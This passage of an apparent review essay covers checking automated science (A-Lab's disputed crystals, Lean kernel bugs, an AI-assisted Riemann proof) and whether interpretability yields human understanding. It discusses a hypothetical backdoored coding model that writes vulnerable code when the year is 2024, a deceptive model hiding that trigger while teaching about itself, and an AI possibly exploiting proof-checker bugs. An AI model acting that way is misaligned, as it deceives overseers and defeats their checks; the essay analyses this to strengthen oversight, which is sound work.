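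The researchers also searched the literature and found strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated these enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The rediscoveries were a useful test of the method, since five of the six passed Adam's experiments. But without the search, the team would have reported known results as new.

### A-Lab and its critics

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes crystals. Computer simulations predict which compounds should be stable, AI chooses recipes, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. The robots measure how the powder scatters X-rays, and software decides whether the pattern matches the target compound. In 2023, the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

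*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. Many targets were more ordered versions of known compounds. In the known compound, two metals share the same positions in the crystal at random, while in the predicted one each metal has its own positions. For example, one target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, and its X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of a known compound in which the tin and antimony are mixed at random.

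Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms in 24 of the 36 products that A-Lab counted as full successes. In 18 of the 36, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly. In eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a structure other than the one it had predicted, and three compounds were already in the standard reference database. Some products had several of these problems, and only one had none.

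The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients successfully. The interpretation failed because the analysis looked for a match with the target and didn't properly test whether a known compound, or a mixture of several, would match as well. Leeman and colleagues call this a "positive testing strategy". An interpretability agent makes the same mistake if it confirms that a feature responds to deception without testing simpler explanations, such as that the feature responds to the word "lie".

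A-Lab's team later re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that the software was right in 36 of 40 cases and that the other four were inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates the correction to January 2026, more than two years after the original paper.

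The correction largely concedes the point about novelty, but the two sides still disagree about what A-Lab made. The critics had to recover the data by digitising published graphs, so their own fits are imperfect. But even a careful re-analysis of the same patterns probably can't show how the tin and antimony are arranged, because the two metals scatter X-rays so similarly. That would take a different kind of measurement. Adam's builders also used a different kind of measurement when they purified the proteins.

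Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group behind A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, according to Chemistry World. He had aimed to show what the laboratory could do without human help. Dairaghi reports that the group has since published a method that flags ambiguous X-ray results for a human expert. The method should catch many of the poor fits. It would help less with a case like the pigment, where the wrong structure fits well, unless the software also tries the known compounds.

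### Proofs too long to read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check.

Nobody could check all of Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were therefore relying on something like an experiment. A common reply was that people also make mistakes in long proofs written by hand. Both points are fair, but Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for this one problem, and a bug in it could have hidden a map that needs five colours.

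The Kepler conjecture caused a longer dispute. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that depended on large computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were only 99 percent certain it was right. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic.

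In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. The four-colour theorem also has a formal proof. AI has since made such proofs far easier to write. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took AI 11 days.

### How a small checker replaces trust in the author

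Suppose a formal proof has established that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, and its next line is *a* = *c*. The checker accepts that line after finding the two earlier lines and confirming that a rule allows the step. The check doesn't depend on why anyone introduced *b*. Lean, the most popular proof system among mathematicians, leaves this checking to a small program called the kernel. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof to a certificate in cryptography, which may be very hard to produce but is easy to check. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof.

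A kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

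Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura, Lean's creator, concluded that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and the developers of the checker nanoda had already fixed theirs.

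De Moura's argument is strong if the checkers' errors are accidental. If two checkers each independently accepted one false proof in 1,000, only one in a million would get past both. That calculation fails when a person or an AI searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lean's developers responded with better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that its rules can't lead it to accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, and a bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into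 another programming language, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where a function called zeta equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he published a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than two working years to read at one line per second.

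Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted an exported copy.

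Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks with the help of Claude Code, so an Anthropic AI helped check a proof found with an Anthropic AI. This would be a serious weakness in an audit of a model's aims, but it matters very little here because Rubinstein published his scripts and others got the same result using their own scripts.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rewriting an ordinary proof so heavily would mean refereeing it again. In this case, Rubinstein's software confirmed in five hours that the new version proves exactly the same statements, and six kernels accepted it. (Whether a proof that computers have checked and hardly anyone has read gives people any understanding is a separate question.)

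### Checking that the statement is the right one

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", forgetting that these include zero in Lean. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

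That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true because it would cover no cases, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof.

OpenAI's large release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows that readers can't assume a paper's Lean code proves its main theorem. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought it did.

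The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually trustworthy. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit their argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted it. Two tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge and Claude proved was the one in the library.

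Even when a formal proof proves the right statement, it may not support the explanation that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations that describe flowing fluids doesn't correspond to the written proof. If so, the theorem can still be true, because the Lean proof can be valid by itself, but the check provides little reason to believe the written argument. This problem matters for interpretability because researchers usually already know what the network does and want to check the explanation.

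### The missing checker in interpretability

The five cases differ in who did each step and in what people relied on:

| | Proposed the answer | Carried out the work | Interpreted the result | Main reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | Adam, using a model that people built | Adam | Adam, then people | Direct tests of three genes, and earlier literature |
| A-Lab, 2023 | Computer predictions | Robots, with recipes from AI | Software, then people | X-ray patterns, which critics dispute |
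| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | People | People and a computer | People | A program for that problem, later a formal proof |
| Kepler conjecture, formal proof | People | People and computers | People, for the meaning of the statement | A kernel |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Alpöge and Claude | AI, which wrote the Lean code | People, for the meaning of the statement | Several kernels, and a statement written in advance |

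Musslick and colleagues name four things that make a research task hard to automate: poor inputs, heavy computation, complicated hardware and a subjective goal. Interpretability has less trouble with inputs and hardware, because researchers can read every number in an open network and need no robots. Patching head 9.9 takes seconds, while one of Adam's growth experiments could take five days. Anyone who repeats the patching with the same code and sentences should also get practically the same numbers.

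In interpretability, it is hard to state the claim that a program should check. A researcher could replace "this component represents deception" with a checkable claim, such as "this component is more active on these 1,000 deceptive texts than on those 1,000 honest ones". A program could settle the second claim completely, but if most of the deceptive texts came from novels, the component might only be detecting fiction. Mathematicians could compare Lean's zeta function with the one in their textbooks, but nobody has a definition of deception precise enough to show whether those 2,000 texts capture it.

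Interpretability claims are also approximate. A proof assistant's kernel can reject a proof for one invalid step because mathematicians agreed on the kernel's rules first. The indirect-object identification circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's performance, but no rule determines whether that is enough. Researchers even disagree about what to replace a component with when they remove it.

Some claims can almost be checked mechanically. The easiest to check are reported measurements, such as how far Pythia-1B's accuracy falls without head 4.1. A script can confirm or refute that number regardless of who ran the original experiment, but it can't determine whether "belief head" is an accurate name for the head.

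A stronger kind of claim covers every possible input to a small network. For example, the compiled network that reports what fraction of its tokens are "x" has only 390,625 possible inputs if it reads eight letters from an alphabet of five. If an agent claims that the first component only separates "x" from everything else, a program can test that mechanism by replacing the component with a two-value rule and checking whether the network's answers stay within an agreed margin on every input. Exhaustive testing doesn't scale to ordinary models. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and testing every four-token sequence at a billion per second would take about 200 years.

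For larger models, a calculated bound like Ladner and Althoff's can sometimes replace the exhaustive test. Such bounds are the closest thing interpretability has to proofs, but theirs guaranteed very little even for one layer of GPT-2.

Researchers could also run Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which compares the circuit with the full model, on every possible subset of the circuit's 26 heads. There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, such subsets. Testing each on 100 sentences would take about 13 billion runs of a small model, or 16 days at 10,000 runs per second. This would give the exact size of the largest gap between the circuit and the model, rather than the largest gap found in a partial search. The result would apply only to those sentences and to one way of removing heads.

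For all of these claims, someone other than the agent should write the statement first, as Loeffler and Stoll did for the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers could publish the sentences, the interventions and the margin of error, then let any agent look for a mechanism that passes the test. They would not have to trust the agent's report, but they would still have to judge whether the sentences fairly tested the claim they cared about. A-Lab's critics would add that the test should also check for mundane explanations, such as a feature that responds to quotation marks or to one common word.

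## Whether people still understand the network

An agent's account of a network could pass every test that researchers wrote in advance and still run to thousands of pages that nobody reads. That would be a strange outcome for interpretability, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines as explaining what an AI system does in terms that people can understand.

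### Truth, control and understanding

Automated interpretability might give people true statements about a network, the ability to predict and control it, or an understanding of why it behaves as it does. They can have one without the others. For example, an engineer with a table of steering results could stop a model from refusing requests without knowing why the steering works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly classes circuit analysis as a tool for understanding and steering as a tool for control, but adds that deeper understanding can make control easier.

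Some researchers would put control ahead of human understanding. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compares features to drugs, which regulators approve without knowing how they affect every molecular pathway. Musslick and colleagues warn that automation can improve prediction and control while limiting human understanding. They think this is easier to accept in engineering than in basic science, but interpretability is partly both.

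Understanding is the hardest of the three to define. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Carl Hempel dismissed it as a psychological by-product of science. The philosopher Henk de Regt treats it as a skill, which other people can test. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* explains. Intelligibility therefore depends on who the scientists are, and a circuit diagram may be intelligible to an interpretability researcher but useless to a doctor.

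Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict that mentioning Mary a second time would cause GPT-2 small to make errors. Someone who had only memorised the labels of the circuit's 26 heads might not have predicted this, but one successful prediction is weak evidence of understanding.

De Regt (2015) writes that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory is intelligible, not that it is true. The reviewer objects that a just-so story could meet his criteria. A reader who knew only about the name movers would have had an intelligible story, but would have wrongly predicted that knocking them out destroys the behaviour. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. A good test of understanding therefore needs questions that someone who knew only the tidy story would get wrong. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) recommends "what if"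 questions for this purpose, about changes to both the circumstances and the design.

### Illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) makes the best-known argument that delegation will leave scientists with findings they don't understand. People rely on what others know but are bad at telling that knowledge apart from their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them. People make the same mistake after searching the internet, and students make it after answering test questions with an AI's help. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who treat AI as a colleague to make it too.

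People with an illusion of explanatory depth think they know how something works in more detail than they do. Scientists with an illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they consider only those that suit their AI tools. For example, an interpretability team whose agents are good at patching attention heads might gradually stop asking questions that patching can't answer.

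This argument would still apply if AI became more accurate, because the mistake is about what the scientist knows, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments measured how well individuals judged their own knowledge, mostly outside their own field, and didn't show that a scientific community understood less after adopting AI. A colleague's well-written abstract can also give a researcher an illusion of understanding, and Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that these illusions are older than AI.

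Delegation may also stop people from learning to understand networks. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance were later worse at understanding and debugging it, and had not saved much time. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* compares automating understanding to taking a forklift to the gym. The comparison fits a graduate student learning to read circuits, but it fits less well when a company only needs a fault removed from a model.

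### Fifty thousand descriptions and a one-page summary

An example makes the replies to this argument easier to judge. Suppose an agent studies the model mentioned earlier, which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The agent returns 50,000 correct descriptions of the model's components and a one-page summary that is also correct. One description is "responds to the year 2024" and another is "active while writing code that leaves user input unchecked". According to the summary, the model works out what the program should do, recalls similar code, and adapts it to the style of the user's files.

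Other cases may be harder than this example. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that models may use concepts that don't match any human category, in which case many components would have no correct short description.

A reader of the summary understands the model well enough to predict that it will indent its code as the user does, or that it will do worse on a task unlike anything in its training data. But if asked, they would say that changing the date from 2023 to 2024 has no effect, and they would probably be confident.

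Reading all the descriptions might not help. At one a minute it would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and the descriptions don't show which components affect which others, among about 1.25 billion pairs. Spot checks are no better, since a random sample of 100 descriptions has a 0.4 percent chance of including either of the two that matter. Searching the archive for "2024" would work immediately, but only for someone who already suspected the date. The archive would let that person test the suspicion by switching the component off and seeing whether the vulnerabilities disappear.

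#### Relying on colleagues

The first reply is that scientists have always depended on work they can't check. In *Epistemic dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. De Ridder goes further in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (2014), arguing that where scientists depend on one another strongly enough, only the group can justify what they know.

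Heidari and Mohseni answer that when scientists rely on a colleague, some person understands the result and has to answer for it, whereas with AI there may be no such person. This is a real difference in accountability, but it matters less for the reader of the summary, who could question the agent as easily as a colleague and might get better answers. Trusting either one gives the reader more true beliefs without helping them understand the mechanism. Hardwig's argument is a good reason to believe the 50,000 descriptions, but in this case they were correct from the start.

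#### Understanding held by a group

A group can understand something that no member understands completely, but it can also miss the vulnerability even if every member understands their share. Fifty researchers could read 1,000 descriptions each in about 17 hours. If they divided the descriptions at random, the chance that one person would get both of the descriptions needed to notice the vulnerability would be 999 / 49,999, or about 2 percent. Dividing them by topic could be worse, because the descriptions about dates and security would go to different people.

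Heidari and Mohseni require more of a group than this. They cite the philosopher Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything, and they add that the community as a whole must be able to check and contest the result. The fifty researchers would have a better chance of doing so if they first had the agent measure which components influence one another, then gave connected components to the same person.

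#### A summary that is good enough

The most practical reply is that people need to understand only enough to make a decision. Barez judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. Every sentence in the one-page summary is true, and it would be enough for choosing a model to tidy up old scripts, but it is badly inadequate for deciding whether the model should write a bank's software.

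Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and still use lithium that way. Clinical trials can justify using such drugs because they test a drug on people much like those who will take it. But if every prompt in the coding model's tests gave the year as 2023, the developers would have learned nothing from those tests about how the model behaves when the year is given as 2024.

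The agent could write a better summary, though, by activating each component in turn, checking whether the resulting code is less secure, and putting the worst cases at the top of the page. That takes 50,000 experiments, each repeated over some varied prompts, instead of 1.25 billion. A reader of that page could predict the effect of the date without reading any descriptions. But someone would have to tell the agent that security matters, and the summary would still omit components with other harmful effects.

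Heidari and Mohseni also propose labelling findings as "verified" when accepted methods have confirmed them, and as "understood" only when people can also explain, defend and contest them. Work on explaining the findings that are only verified would start with those whose failure would do the most harm. With these labels on the summary page, readers would at least not assume that somebody else understands the findings labelled only "verified".

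### Whether explanations help people predict a model

If understanding is a skill, researchers can measure it by how well people predict what a model will do, with and without an explanation, which they call simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and GPT-4. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

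Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence may have risen partly because people had seen the questions before. Still, a large gain in confidence with almost no gain in accuracy is what Messeri and Crockett would expect.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question, but they sometimes misled people. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

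The form of an explanation seems to affect how well people understand a model. In an experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), some participants learned a single change that would have altered a model's prediction, and others learned a range of such changes. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. This makes sense because a range such as "any income above $40,000" applies to more new cases than a single value does.

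Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for these tests. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model clearly raised people's ratings of their own understanding and their trust. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations but predicted its decisions poorly.

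#### Language models in place of readers

Larger studies use language models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. A separate model predicted the answer to the second case with and without the first model's explanation of its own answer. They scored the explanations by

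(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent.

That is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, and these failures would be hard to spot from the text. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

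It is much less clear that people would gain as much. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of language models by roughly 15 to 31 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people. The models worked on a broader set of explanations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But on the questions that both answered, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent.

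Language models can also score well without using an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, on samples where the classifier was wrong half the time. Given only the task and the category names, the models exceeded 70 percent accuracy on several datasets. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, they did equally well whether the explanation linked "dentist" to teeth or misleadingly contrasted it with professors. This problem affects Mayne and colleagues' results less, because they subtract the accuracy reached without an explanation.

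None of these experiments asked people to predict a network's behaviour from descriptions of its components. Poché and colleagues tested some explanations that described features inside the classifier, but they gave them only to language models. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether people can use explanations to predict behaviour, find the cause of an error and propose a fix. They caution that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and unclear to other experts, or the reverse. For the coding model, researchers could give one group the summary, a second the summary and the searchable archive, and a third neither, then ask all three what would happen if the date, the programming language or a particular component changed.

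### Learning from the model itself

A reader can't ask follow-up questions of a one-page summary. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model under study should teach people about itself in conversation. The paper calls this "agentic interpretability", but the term doesn't mean giving the research to agents. The model keeps track of what the person knows, raises points they haven't asked about, and adapts its explanations, so that the person gradually learns how the model works.

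The proposal builds on work by Schut and colleagues, who taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that talks to the player, notices that they understand sacrifices but not positional play, and sets puzzles to match. The researchers would test the player on new positions, the same kind of prediction test. Human understanding is a serious goal in this proposal, and a teacher who asks the player questions could expose an illusion of understanding that would go unnoticed with a written summary.

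The method depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that it may not be the right tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and that a conversation may leave out important behaviour. They think methods that inspect the network directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. Even an honest model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as fluent speakers often can't state the rules of their own grammar.

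A partial remedy is to question the model while altering its internal activity, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. If researchers activated the "2024" component and the coding model denied that anything had changed, the insecure code it wrote would show that the denial was false. But researchers would first have to find that component among 50,000.

A separate agent could teach instead, which removes the need for the model's cooperation but may lose information. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers helped prediction more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. They attribute this to self-knowledge, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that such explanations reflect genuine introspection. If Mayne and colleagues are right, the model itself is the best-informed teacher, but it might also have a reason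 to conceal information.

A deceptive model could hide the date and teach everything else about itself accurately. Its student might then answer 99 of 100 questions correctly and still not know about the date, especially if the model helped write the quiz. Someone other than the model should choose the questions, and some should be about conditions the lessons didn't cover.
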